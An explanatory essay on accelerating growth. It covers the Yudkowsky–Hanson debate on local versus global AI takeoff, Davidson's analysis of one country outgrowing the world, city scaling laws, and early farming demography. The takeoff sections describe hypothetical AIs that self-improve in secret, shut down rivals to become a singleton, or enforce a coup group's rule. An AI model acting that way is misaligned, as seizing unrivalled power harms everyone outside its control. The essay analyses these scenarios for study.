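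Tasmania also shows that isolated people can lose knowledge, since its inhabitants once made bone tools and later stopped. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained such losses with a mathematical model, which Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) describes. Henrich concluded that Tasmania's population, about 4,000 in the eighteenth century, had at some point become too small to pass complex skills from one generation to the next. Kremer notes that if technology can decay, a small enough society may stagnate or die out instead of growing slowly, but he doubts that this matters much for the world as a whole.

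Less complete isolation had milder effects. The sea separated Britain from the continent around 5500 BC, and Britain fell behind until immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. Kremer describes a similar pattern in Japan, where immigrants also brought the new knowledge.

### Yudkowsky's local and global takeoffs

A *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *New report*, which announced his paper, Yudkowsky described the question of locality as whether a takeoff would happen in one project or in the whole economy. The paper sets out two extremes.

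| | Extremely local | Extremely global |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange between AIs | Designs differ so much that an AI finds it easier to relearn a lesson from data than to import it | Designs are similar, and AIs trade code and insights freely |
| Secrecy | Leading projects publish little | Selling an innovation pays far better than keeping it |
| Number of projects | Few | Very many |
| Source of improvement | One unshared advance makes an AI's self-improvement self-sustaining | Nearly all improvement comes from other AIs and published research |
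| Size of a single AI | It can use ever more hardware and still pursue one set of goals | It has to split into parts, which then pursue goals of their own |
| Fate of laggards | A late surge in the leader's abilities puts it out of reach | Cheap knowledge lets them catch up, and nobody conquers them |

Most of these conditions fit into the two-economy model. Incompatible designs and secrecy lower both s and c. The surge raises the growth rate, so a fixed delay becomes a larger gap. In Yudkowsky's example, a competitor is seven days behind. If the leader learns to build advanced nanotechnology in that time, it can shut the competitor down and become what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a single power with no rivals.

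Yudkowsky thinks that large enough returns would make the other conditions irrelevant. He imagines a trick that gives its finder superintelligence within five seconds. Nobody else is likely to find it in that time, and the finder has no reason to sell it, since no buyer could offer as much as the finder could gain by using it alone. He calls this case too extreme to be plausible, but it shows that the finder only has to keep the trick secret for as long as the surge lasts.

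He leans towards the local extreme, mostly because he expects large returns when an AI improves its own mind. He gives less weight to the incompatibility of AI designs. He had seen that this could change in chess, where programs improved faster once their developers began sharing code, and he came to consider the global extreme "not completely unthinkable". He also thinks the outcome might be close enough to depend on policy. A well-funded project with good intentions could perhaps build enough of a lead to become a singleton in a world where open research would otherwise have kept projects at a similar level.

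Economic history plays little part in this. Yudkowsky doubts that growth would explode without improvements to minds themselves. He finds it plausible that, without them, technology would change about as much between 2000 and 2100 as it did in the previous century.

A takeoff could spread to all machines and still leave people out. A human brain could not use a new way of thinking that one AI can send to another, so s between machines and people might be close to zero even if it were 1 between machines. Yudkowsky compares people in that situation to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign capital. AIs could find ways around the barrier to help people, but other investments would be more profitable, so this would happen only if some AIs cared about people for their own sake.

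### Hanson's doubts about architecture

Hanson accepts much of the reasoning but rejects a premise. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, published on Overcoming Bias after the two debated in 2011, he describes how a local takeoff could work. In this scenario, there are powerful undiscovered insights into thinking in general, and using each one requires a redesigned mind. A team finds one and builds an AI around it. That AI finds the next insight sooner than all the other teams together, redesigns itself and repeats the process. Eventually it learns so fast that within weeks it knows more than everyone else combined.

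He doubts that many such insights exist. Studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and that the rare broad ones usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so he expects it to improve piecemeal. New architectures, or overall designs for a mind, mostly rearrange old ones, and most successes in AI have come when hardware became cheap enough for existing methods. He adds that Doug Lenat, who wrote the program whose architecture Yudkowsky most admired, concluded from it that the main obstacle was how little knowledge the program contained.

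When a reader of Overcoming Bias pointed Hanson to Yudkowsky's discussion of locality, Hanson took it as confirmation that Yudkowsky expected one project to grow so much faster mainly because of architecture. He replied that he just hadn't "seen architecture as that important". Yudkowsky's stated main reason is broader than architecture, since an AI could also reinvest in faster or larger hardware. But Hanson had already set such advantages aside because every competing team would have them, so they could make all AIs improve quickly without putting any one ahead.

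Yudkowsky takes the chimpanzee case as a sign that a better brain design can give an overwhelming lead. Hanson thinks humans gained the ability to accumulate knowledge through culture, an ability that brings little benefit until a species has enough of it. Chimpanzees could neither copy human culture nor earn a living alongside it, while latecomers to farming and industry could still gain a great deal. On both accounts, the lead grew because knowledge didn't spread from humans to chimpanzees. They disagree about whether a small change in architecture could create a similar barrier between one AI and the rest. Hanson writes in *Foom Debate, Again* that earlier jumps in growth came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations.

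In his 2014 Overcoming Bias review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson asks how a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could out-innovate a world that is already trying its best. In the two-economy model, an isolated project that is a thousandth the size of the world and equally good at research grows at a thousandth of the world's rate. Its k would have to be a thousand times higher to match the world's growth. Reading other people's research hardly helps, because everyone else reads it too, and a project that keeps its own work secret earns nothing from selling it.

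Hanson sees no way for one project to get such an advantage. He argues that a mind needs thousands of good components to perform well at many tasks, so a mind that innovates far better would need thousands of better ones, which is more than a small team could produce. Yudkowsky would have to answer that a few changes to how a mind works could improve all the components at once. The growth record doesn't settle this, because people in past economies could not redesign their own brains.

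A comment under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the debate, argues that computing power has mattered much more in later AI systems than Yudkowsky expected, and clever algorithms less. This is some evidence that a lead is less likely to come from a single secret insight. It does not make large leads less likely in general, because chips are rival goods and a competitor who learns how a data centre works still has to build one.

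Hanson compares expecting a single project to take over the world to expecting, in the year 1000, that one blacksmith would invent industry and use it to rule. A commenter on the blog replied that although no blacksmith took over the world, some countries gained a great advantage from industry, and Europe as a whole used it to dominate other continents. Hanson's argument from scale is much weaker when the leader is a large country rather than a small team.

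### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson supposes that AI and robots can do all human work, which makes growth accelerate. If every country follows the same hyperbolic curve in isolation, the largest pulls away, as in the example of sizes 1.1 and 1. This would matter only if growth became very fast, with output doubling every couple of years, which Davidson thinks is plausible.

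Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it grew on its own while the other countries traded with one another, they would form an economy three times as large and grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output through its lead in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. If the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would go from 25% to 73%. The share itself can't rise eightfold, since that would take it past 100%. The United States and its allies together already produce more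 than half of world output, and he thinks China might pass half if it led in AI.

Even for a bloc with a majority of world output, the result depends heavily on how strongly growth accelerates. In Davidson's curve, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. Suppose a bloc starts with 55% of world output, and that it and the rest of the world grow in isolation, each at a rate proportional to a power of its own output. The table shows the bloc's share for several values of that power.

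| Power of output | Case | Share after world output grows 10-fold | After 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steady exponential growth | 55% | 55% |
| 0.24 | Full automation with r = 0.32 | 59% | 65% |
| 0.55 | Roodman's fit to history | 67% | 87% |
| 1 | Davidson's curve | 81% | 98% |

Erdil and Besiroglu thought output could grow about a hundredfold before it met limits on land and energy. With research returns like those measured in the United States, a bloc that started with 55% of world output would still have barely two-thirds of it at that point. A bloc growing superexponentially in isolation can therefore reach near-total dominance only if its growth accelerates strongly or keeps accelerating for a very long time.

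Another difficulty is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on specialised steps in several other countries. Davidson replies that if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country that had produced more than half of world output would still do so. It could also loosen its trade ties gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get terms that preserved its lead. When output doubles every year or faster, a country soon recovers from a temporary loss.

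That reply assumes the break hurts both sides equally. If a country with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its production while the rest of the world lost one-third, its share would drop to 43%, below the threshold. Which side would lose more depends on who controls the components that are hardest to replace.

Davidson also considers whether a bloc would hold together. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the bloc. He thinks a shared ideology could prevent such a split, and that within a single country the government could forbid it.

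He finds copying the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover each new technology, while followers can imitate it, as Japan and China did during their rapid growth in the twentieth century. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek used and improved on American companies' training techniques to build its R1 model. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, even a chart of how the model's performance rose with computing time made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a company's AI can train their own models on its outputs, and someone who buys a chip or a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

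Trade would also move production abroad. The leading country would have abundant machine intelligence, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and workers are elsewhere. An American AI might earn the most by telling workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. If several AI companies competed for this business, the factory owners might keep most of the profit. A government that banned such sales would cost its own companies a lot of revenue and might send their customers to foreign rivals.

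Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure how hard that would be or whether any country would try. Many Americans would object to making friendly democracies and themselves poorer just to increase their country's share of the world economy. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led alliance that extends its export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try, using obedient AIs to enforce the restrictions.

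A company could keep its secrets more easily than a country, but it would start with much less capital. Davidson imagines a firm that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If rivals would catch up after nine months, the firm's capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's by then. He had estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AI can replace human workers. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later judged the scenario more plausible because the race would begin only after AI had rapidly improved its own software, by which time the firm would have much more capable systems.

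Even a successful leader might not stay ahead, since followers could catch up once its technology could improve no further. Davidson thinks resources in space could make the lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of the rest would keep its advantage even after everyone had the same technology. He leaves open whether a country with only 60% of world output could claim nearly all of that energy by getting to space first.

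## Whether concentrating innovators in one place raises their output

If large groups of innovators discover more per person than small ones, a leader can pull ahead without keeping its discoveries secret. It could sell all of them and still earn more per person than its smaller competitors, then spend the money on further growth. Kremer's model excludes this possibility because it assumes that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on population size.

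### One large group or two small ones

Write F(N) for the number of different discoveries that N people make in a year when they work together. The test is whether one group of 2N people finds more than two separate groups of N. If the small groups publish everything, the world can use all their discoveries, but some of these will be the same. Let d be the share of each group's discoveries that the other group also makes. Between them the two groups find (2 − d) × F(N) different things, so the large group does better if

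F(2N) > (2 − d) × F(N).

Suppose F(N) is proportional to N^β, where β is not the β in the earlier formula for software. Without duplication, the large group makes more discoveries than the two small groups combined only if β is above 1. If a fifth of each small group's discoveries duplicate the other's, the large group makes more distinct discoveries whenever β is above 0.85. It can therefore do better despite diminishing returns, just because its members know what the others are working on. Two small groups could get much of this benefit by telling each other their plans as well as their results. Any remaining advantage would have to come from working side by side or under one management.

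### How output rises with the size of a city

Cities provide most of the evidence on β. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, collected totals for hundreds of cities and fitted each to the formula

Y = Y₀ × N^β,

where N is a city's population and Y is its total of something, such as wages or patents. In the table, R² is the share of the variation between cities that the fit accounts for. The last column follows from β.

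| Quantity | Cities and year | β | R² | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | US, 2001 | 1.27 | 0.72 | +21% |
| Inventors | US, 2001 | 1.25 | 0.76 | +19% |
| Private research employment | US, 2002 | 1.34 | 0.92 | +27% |
| Total wages | US, 2002 | 1.12 | 0.96 | +9% |
| Output | China, 2002 | 1.15 | 0.96 | +11% |
| Output | EU, 1999–2003 | 1.26 | 0.64 | +20% |
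| Serious crimes | US, 2003 | 1.16 | 0.89 | +12% |
| Housing | US, 1990 | 1.00 | 0.99 | none |
| Road surface | Germany, 2002 | 0.83 | 0.87 | −11% |

By these figures, a city of two million produces 21% more patents than two cities of one million combined.

But the table is much weaker evidence about the productivity of innovators than about where they live. Patents rise as N^1.27 and inventors as N^1.25, so a city ten times as large has only about 5% more patents per inventor. It has about 15% fewer patents per person employed in private research, although the employment figures cover fewer cities and a different year. The comparison with inventors probably understates the advantage of large cities, because counts of inventors usually come from patent records and leave out researchers who never patent anything. Still, most of the 21% seems to come from large cities having more innovators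 among their residents, whereas the test holds the number of innovators fixed.

### From city size to accelerating growth

Bettencourt and colleagues also derived a theory of growth from these exponents. Suppose a city has Y₀ × N^β to spend each year. Keeping each resident costs u a year, and adding a new one costs v. Whatever the city does not spend on upkeep goes into adding people, so

Y₀ × N^β = u × N + v × N',

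where N' is the number of people added in a year. Dividing by v × N gives the growth rate:

N'/N = (Y₀ × N^(β − 1) − u) / v.

If β is 1, the size of the city drops out and growth is exponential. With β below 1, growth slows as the city gets larger, and stops when its resources only just cover upkeep. With β above 1, the growth rate rises with size. Once the city is large enough for upkeep to take only a small part of its resources, this is close to the hyperbolic formula, with β − 1 as the power of size. The formula then gives an infinite population after roughly

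v / ((β − 1) × Y₀ × N^(β − 1)) years.

For wages and patents the power is between 0.12 and 0.27, well below the 0.55 that Roodman fitted to world output.

Bettencourt and colleagues took v to be about 20 years' worth of upkeep, since a person takes roughly that long to reach productive maturity. They estimated that a city of a million people would reach its infinite date in about 50 years. With β at 1.1, a city of ten million would take about 40. The 50-year estimate also assumes that Y₀ equals u, meaning that someone living entirely alone could only just support themselves. If such a person produced twice their upkeep, the estimate would fall to about 25 years.

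A real city runs short of resources long before then. When its resources no longer cover upkeep, its population starts to fall. A smaller city also produces less per person if β is above 1, so the shortage gets worse and the city collapses. A major innovation can prevent this by giving the city more resources per person, which starts a new growth curve with a later date at which it would reach infinity. But the city is larger by now, so the new curve would reach infinity in less time than the last one, and the next innovation has to come sooner.

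At β = 1.1, the available time shrinks by only 7% with each doubling of the population, but the intervals still add up to a finite time. If the first innovation had to arrive within 50 years, and each one carried the city through a single doubling, infinitely many would be needed within about 750 years. Innovations that leave the exponent above 1 therefore only delay the divergence.

Bettencourt and colleagues found some support for this in the history of New York, where successive periods of accelerating growth got shorter, with brief slowdowns between them. A curve with β = 1.09 fits these periods well. But New York is only one city, and the theory uses differences between cities in a single year to predict how each city changes over time. A town that grows to the size of New York may not resemble it. Cities can also attract adults raised elsewhere, which the world as a whole cannot do.

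### Talent, boundaries and loose fits

Large cities may have higher wages partly because people who would earn more anywhere choose to live in them. A 2023 study by Butts, Jaworski and Kitchens adjusts for this and estimates that the American urban wage premium fell from 16.2% in 1950 to around 5% in 2010. Without this adjustment, Boustan, Bunten and Hearey put the 2010 premium above 35%. If both estimates are right, most of the raw difference in wages comes from who chooses to live in cities. Moving everyone into one city would not reproduce that part of the gain, because it would not change the population's average talent.

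The exponents also depend on where a city's boundary is drawn. If a city centre has a million residents and 200,000 commuters, and statisticians credit it with everyone's output but count only its residents, output per person looks 20% too high. Larger centres may draw more commuters per resident, which would push β up. Bettencourt and colleagues reduced this problem in the United States by using metropolitan areas, which include the places where many commuters live. For China they used administrative units, and they said that better boundaries would be desirable everywhere.

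The high R² values are weak evidence of increasing returns. Larger cities have more of nearly everything, so population would account for most of the variation in total patents even if every city had the same average number per person. Patents *per person* are a better test, and the published exponent and R² together imply that population accounts for only about 10% of the variation in them, and about 22% of the variation in wages per person. The average slope may still be right, but most of the difference between cities in these per-person figures has some other cause.

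### Patent citations and inventors who move

Researchers have tried to identify the cause more directly by tracking the movement of ideas or people. A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, so its citations might show where knowledge has travelled. But industries cluster, so a semiconductor patent from California may cite another from California only because many semiconductor firms are there.

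Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, used control patents to account for where related research was already taking place. In an invented example, 8% of the patents that cite a Boston invention come from Boston, as do 6% of comparable patents that do not cite it. Only the two-point difference would count as a sign that knowledge stays near its source. In the actual data, citing patents were more likely than the controls to come from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the patent they cited. The difference was most significant within metropolitan areas, and it faded with time.

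The result depends on choosing good controls. If "semiconductors" is too broad a category, a cluster of firms that all make one kind of chip can be mistaken for evidence of local learning. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* applies the same design to American patents granted between 1976 and 2006, and uses several measures of how similar two technologies are to address this problem.

Even with better controls, a citation need not mean that the inventor learned anything from the cited patent, because lawyers and patent examiners add citations too. Arora, Belenzon and Lee (2017), in *Reversed Citations and the Localization of Knowledge Spillovers*, examined citations that are unlikely to reflect any transfer of knowledge from the older invention. Their evidence challenges the view that local learning explains why citations are concentrated nearby. They accept that local learning may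 exist but doubt that patent citations can measure it.

Following inventors avoids the question of what a citation means. Moretti (2021) tracked 109,846 inventors over time in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*. Inventors produced considerably more patents, and better ones, after moving to a city with a large cluster in their own field. Lasting differences in talent can't explain this, because the same people are compared before and after a move. Timing still might, if inventors tend to get offers from large clusters just as their work starts to go well. They may also move to an employer with better equipment, though if large clusters attract such employers, that is one way cluster size helps.

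Inventors who move to a larger cluster may produce more without raising total output, because the cluster they leave gets smaller. Suppose output per inventor rises by 5% whenever a cluster doubles in size. Merging two equal clusters then raises their combined output by 5%, and merging ten raises it by 18%. But if the benefit levelled off beyond some size, moving people from a small cluster to a very large one could lower the total. Moretti concludes that clustering produces large gains for the United States as a whole.

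Much of the possible gain from concentrating inventors may already have been realised. According to Moretti, the ten largest clusters contain 69% of American inventors in computer science, 77% in semiconductors and 59% in biology.

This is the best evidence in the group that β is above 1 for innovators themselves. But a cluster contains many competing employers, and a small firm can benefit by renting an office there. If the leading companies in a field, such as AI, share a city, its size helps all of them and doesn't necessarily put any one of them ahead.

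### Why no city has absorbed the economy

If people are more productive in large cities, more of them should move there, making those cities more productive still. But the largest cities have not drawn everyone away from smaller ones. According to Hanson's *A City Is A Village Of Villages*, roughly half the population of industrial societies lives in metropolitan areas of between 100,000 and ten million people.

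Hanson based a parody on this in his blog post *Is The City-ularity Near?*. He starts from the price of land around New York, which one analysis put at $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006. Hanson calculated that the area had over 30% of the value of all property in developed countries in 2002. The figures he lists give about 27%, and a fivefold rise in four years suggests that they are not very reliable. But his argument requires only that the land is extremely valuable, mainly because people expect to benefit from meeting others there.

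He then imagines that someone discovers a deep mathematical theory of cities. New York's layout dates largely from the time of horses and typewriters, so a city designed around current technology should be much better. Each improvement would attract more people and make the next improvement more valuable. The designers could spend their trillions on better theories and cities, and finally on a war machine to enslave everyone else.

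Hanson writes that nobody worries about this because what makes a city work is "mostly getting lots of details right". Nobody understands those details well enough to redesign them all at once, and changing any of them takes resources. He expects minds to improve gradually for the same reason.

The analogy is weaker for testing changes. The builder of a new city has to move an enormous amount of material and persuade millions of people to come before finding out whether the design works, whereas a software developer can test a change overnight and undo it in the morning. Quick tests would speed up improvement even if Hanson is right that each gain is small, but they would not necessarily make improvement sudden or confine it to one project.

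Hanson's argument is about design rather than size, and it doesn't explain why the cities that already work best stop growing. The usual explanation is crowding. At constant density, the distance from the edge of a round city to its centre rises with the square root of its population, so commutes get longer. Roads also get more congested, and land near the centre gets more expensive. Bettencourt and colleagues found that housing costs also rise more than proportionally with population, at about the same rate as average wealth, so much of the extra income goes to landowners.

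These costs can limit a city even when β stays above 1. In a simple example, wages per person rise as N^0.12, as in the American data. Transport and land costs start at a tenth of wages and rise as N^0.5, an assumption based on the length of commutes.

| Population | Wage per person | Transport and land | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 10 million | 132 | 32 | 100 |
| 100 million | 174 | 100 | 74 |

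Residents are best off in a city of around ten million people. Beyond that size, the city still has increasing returns in production, but people have no reason to move there. If transport and land cost half as much at every size, the best size rises about sixfold.

A firm can escape most of these drawbacks by spreading over many sites, though its employees then lose the benefit of being close together. A larger firm also has other drawbacks, because managers have more people to coordinate and information passes through more people. Bettencourt and colleagues thought their conclusions would very likely extend to companies, but all their data came from cities. Geoffrey West, a co-author, has since argued that companies, unlike cities, have returns that grow more slowly than their size.

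Land and commuting would hardly limit a firm whose workers were computer programs. Its data centres would need power and cooling, but the programs could exchange messages across a continent in a fraction of a second. The firm's maximum useful size would depend more on how well the programs could coordinate.

Yudkowsky expects an AI to avoid much of that problem by being a single mind. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from the 2008 debate, he points out that a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees are no substitute for one human. He also thinks that a thousand scientists who read one another's papers could not match one "superscientist" who had read them all and could connect their contents directly, because words convey so little of what happens in a person's head. If he is right, the gains from concentrating intelligence are larger than evidence from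 cities suggests.

But he also says that better "software" almost certainly accounts for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of brain size. He complains that people who believe groups are superior have never compared a hundred humans with one mind whose brain is fifty times as large, but the case for the single mind lacks that comparison too.

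## The agricultural revolution

For about 200,000 years, everybody lived by hunting and gathering. Then, between roughly 12,000 and 5,000 years ago, at least seven groups with no known contact with one another took up farming. In *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, Matranga (2024) places these groups in the Fertile Crescent, sub-Saharan Africa, northern China, southern China, the Andes, Mexico and North America. Farming spread from these regions to almost all the land where crops could grow.

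Domestication was slow. Ripe wild wheat drops its grains, but domesticated wheat holds them until threshing. Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies calculated in 1990 that harvesting with sickles could have made holding the grains a universal trait within two centuries. In the archaeological record, the change took at least a thousand years and perhaps three thousand. According to *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001), people in the Near East were gathering the probable ancestors of wheat and barley about 11,000 years ago. Two thousand years later, the villagers of Jarmo, near the Zagros Mountains, grew early domesticated varieties but still processed seeds in much the same way.

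Farming raised typical population densities from less than one hunter-gatherer per square mile to 20 or more farmers. But the first farmers were shorter than hunter-gatherers and had more joint disease, which suggests that they ate less and worked harder.

### Births and deaths in the cemeteries

The standard account is that farming set off a surge in population, and its main evidence comes from graves. Bocquet-Appel (2008), in *Explaining the Neolithic Demographic Transition*, used data from 133 cemeteries to calculate what proportion of people who died after the age of five were under 20. A high proportion mainly reflects a high birth rate rather than disease, because where women have many children, much of the population is young, and so are many of the dead. The proportion rose from about 20% when farming arrived to about 30% a thousand years later.

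From this he infers that yearly births rose from 40 per thousand people to at least 53, or from about five children per woman to about seven. His later article *When the world's population took off* (2011) also puts the increase at two births per woman. For the Levant, *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports a much larger estimated rise, from 4.5 to 10 births per woman. Bocquet-Appel thinks settled women recovered sooner after each birth because they spent less energy on walking and carrying children and ate more cereals. The Nunamiut of northern Alaska had a similar burst of births when they settled between 1950 and 1965.

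The cemeteries are good evidence that women had more children, but they do not reveal the death rate in the same way, so they provide little evidence of how fast the population grew. If deaths had stayed at 40 per thousand while births rose steadily to 53, growth would have reached 1.3% a year, and the population would have multiplied about 600-fold within the thousand years. Bocquet-Appel considers this impossible. He therefore assumes that deaths rose close behind births, because of dirty water, diseases from livestock and reduced breastfeeding. In his model, life expectancy falls from about 25 years to 18, and the population grows by only 0.1–0.2% a year. He did not measure that growth rate, but chose it because it is typical of preindustrial populations.

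*Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes the same theory with a faster start, in which the population grows by 1–2% a year until deaths catch up and growth stops. A population grows about sevenfold in a century at 2% a year or in a thousand years at 0.2%, so a region could have filled up either way.

### Radiocarbon dates as a head count

Using radiocarbon data, however, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016) found in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* that populations of early farmers and foragers living at the same time grew at the same long-run rate, about 0.04% a year.

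People leave behind charcoal, bones and other organic remains, which archaeologists can date by how much of their radioactive carbon has decayed. If more people leave more remains, the number of dates from a given century indicates how large the population was compared with other centuries. Each measurement gives a range of possible calendar years, so researchers add up the ranges to get a curve. They correct the curve for losses, since older material has had longer to rot or wash away. Zahid and colleagues used a correction in which remains from 13,000 years ago are less than half as likely to survive as remains from 6,000 years ago. A population growing at a constant rate appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the slope gives the rate.

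They applied this to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the forager population there grew by an average of 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Published estimates for Europe, where people were farming or taking up farming, were about the same, as were estimates for Australia and for North America as a whole. Bettinger (2016) accepted both the method and the result in a commentary, *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*.

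If these figures are right, the first of Hanson's jumps in growth was also much smaller than he estimated. At his fitted rate, farming societies grew less than twice as fast as foragers who doubled every 1,700 years, not 250 times as fast.

The correction for losses is not a serious weakness, since the rate for Wyoming and Colorado without it is still only 0.053%. Short-term swings are harder to interpret because the amount of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere has varied, which makes dates bunch together in some centuries. Zahid and colleagues simulated a steadily growing population a thousand times and found that this bunching probably caused several of the spikes in their curve. Other swings, in which the population grew or shrank more than ten times as fast as the long-run average, were too large to explain that way.

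Changes in how people live could bias the method more. If farmers left twice as many datable remains per person as foragers did, a region that took up farming over a thousand years would appear to grow by 0.07% a year, more than the rate the method is supposed to measure, even if its population didn't change. A longer period would also give a lower average growth rate, because the curve for Wyoming and Colorado levels off after 6,000 years ago and then declines. Zahid and colleagues think the decline was local, because the curve for the whole continent doesn't show it.

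### What an average over thousands of years can hide

Anthropologists have observed forager populations growing far faster than 0.04% a year. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, collected the rates for recent foragers shown below beside the other estimates.

| People | Evidence | Growth per year | Length of period |
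|---|---|---|---|
| Five recent foraging peoples | Censuses and life tables | 0.26–2% | decades |
| Sámi foragers, while growing | Tax records from 1553 on | 1–3% | decades |
| Early farmers | Cemeteries, with assumed deaths | 0.1–0.2% | about 1,000 years |
| Foragers in Wyoming and Colorado | Radiocarbon | 0.041% | 7,000 years |

Growth rates are lower over longer periods. Foragers cannot have kept up the rates in the first two rows for long, since at 1% a year 100 people become billions in less than 2,000 years. Records show that the Sámi population instead grew quickly for a few decades and then crashed, once when Russian and Swedish war parties ravaged the area and at other times when game ran short.

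To see how such a history would look in radiocarbon dates, Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population that boomed and crashed every 50 to 100 years below a ceiling set by how much food the land produced. They drew 5,000 dates from this history and ran them through the usual method. The resulting curve showed none of the booms and crashes and followed the ceiling instead, growing by 0.1% a year while the land's productivity rose by 0.07%. On this view, the 0.04% growth measured in Wyoming and Colorado reflects how fast the land's capacity to feed foragers improved, and is almost no evidence about birth and death rates.

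Zahid and colleagues checked their reading against published estimates of world population, which seem to support it: they show growth of 0.043% a year from 12,000 to 2,000 years ago. But Tallavaara and Jørgensen point out that researchers usually assume the prehistoric part of such series rather than infer it from data.

Likewise, farmers having the same average growth rate as foragers doesn't rule out a surge in farming populations. Suppose a region's population density rises from one person per square mile to 20 in a few centuries and is otherwise stable for 7,000 years. Its average growth over the whole period is 0.043% a year, almost exactly the rate that Zahid and colleagues found for foragers.

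Studies with a finer time scale do find surges. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compared skeletons with radiocarbon dates. The skeletons suggest about 720 years of growth after farming arrived, followed by nearly 1,000 years of relative stability. The study found no significant trend over the Neolithic as a whole. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds that the population of the central Mediterranean began to rise about 8,100 years ago, peaked around 600 years later and then declined for a thousand years. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* finds a marked change in growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu about a century after rice farming began there.

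Growth sped up when people took up farming, but usually for centuries rather than millennia. This looks more like a population filling newly productive land than a permanent rise in the growth rate.

### Why farming began when it did

If crowding and accumulated knowledge led people to farm, the origin of farming would be a case of increasing returns. *The agricultural demographic transition during and after the agriculture inventions*, another of Bocquet-Appel's articles, describes a loop in which population was both the cause and the effect of the change. *Human-Plant Coevolution* models a similar loop, in which people improve the plants they rely on, the better plants feed more people, and the larger population again puts pressure on its food supply.

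Some evidence for this comes from eastern North America, where farming began independently. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* finds that the population grew significantly between 6,400 and 5,500 years ago, just before people there domesticated their first plants, as one would expect if crowding drove domestication. But the population only doubled between about 6,900 and 5,200 years ago, a growth rate of 0.04% a year. Forager populations in Wyoming and Colorado grew as fast for 7,000 years without farming. The eastern population had also grown significantly in two earlier periods, neither of which led to domestication.

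Richerson and colleagues object more generally that populations can grow so fast that they are nearly always pressing on their food supply. A band growing 1% a year would fill a territory with room for 20 times as many people in 300 years. Population pressure was therefore present for most of human history and cannot explain why farming began only 12,000 years ago. They argue that the pace of the shift to farming depended instead on how fast people innovated. This weakens the case that crowding triggered farming, but larger populations may still innovate faster, which is the part of the loop that matters in Kremer's model.

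Their own explanation for the timing is the climate. During the last ice age, much of the world was dry, and the air contained less carbon dioxide, which plants need to grow. The climate was also extremely unstable. Greenland's ice records abrupt warmings and coolings, some of which lasted only a decade or two. Off California, the sea temperature varied by about 8°C, compared with about 2°C since. If domestication took a thousand years or more, a climate that became unsuitable for it every few centuries would have ended most attempts early.

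Farming became possible after the climate settled about 11,600 years ago, and Richerson and colleagues think competition then made it compulsory in the long run. Groups that got more food from their land grew more numerous and pushed out or converted their neighbours. When Europeans arrived in western North America and Australia, people there still lived by hunting and gathering, even in areas that seem highly suitable for crops. Richerson and colleagues treat such cases as natural experiments in what slows innovation.

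Matranga doubts that a better climate is enough to explain farming, because areas near the Equator had similar conditions for tens of thousands of years and nobody farmed there. Richerson and colleagues offer a partial answer. Sediments from the Arabian Sea and the tropical Atlantic record many of the same climate swings as Greenland's ice.

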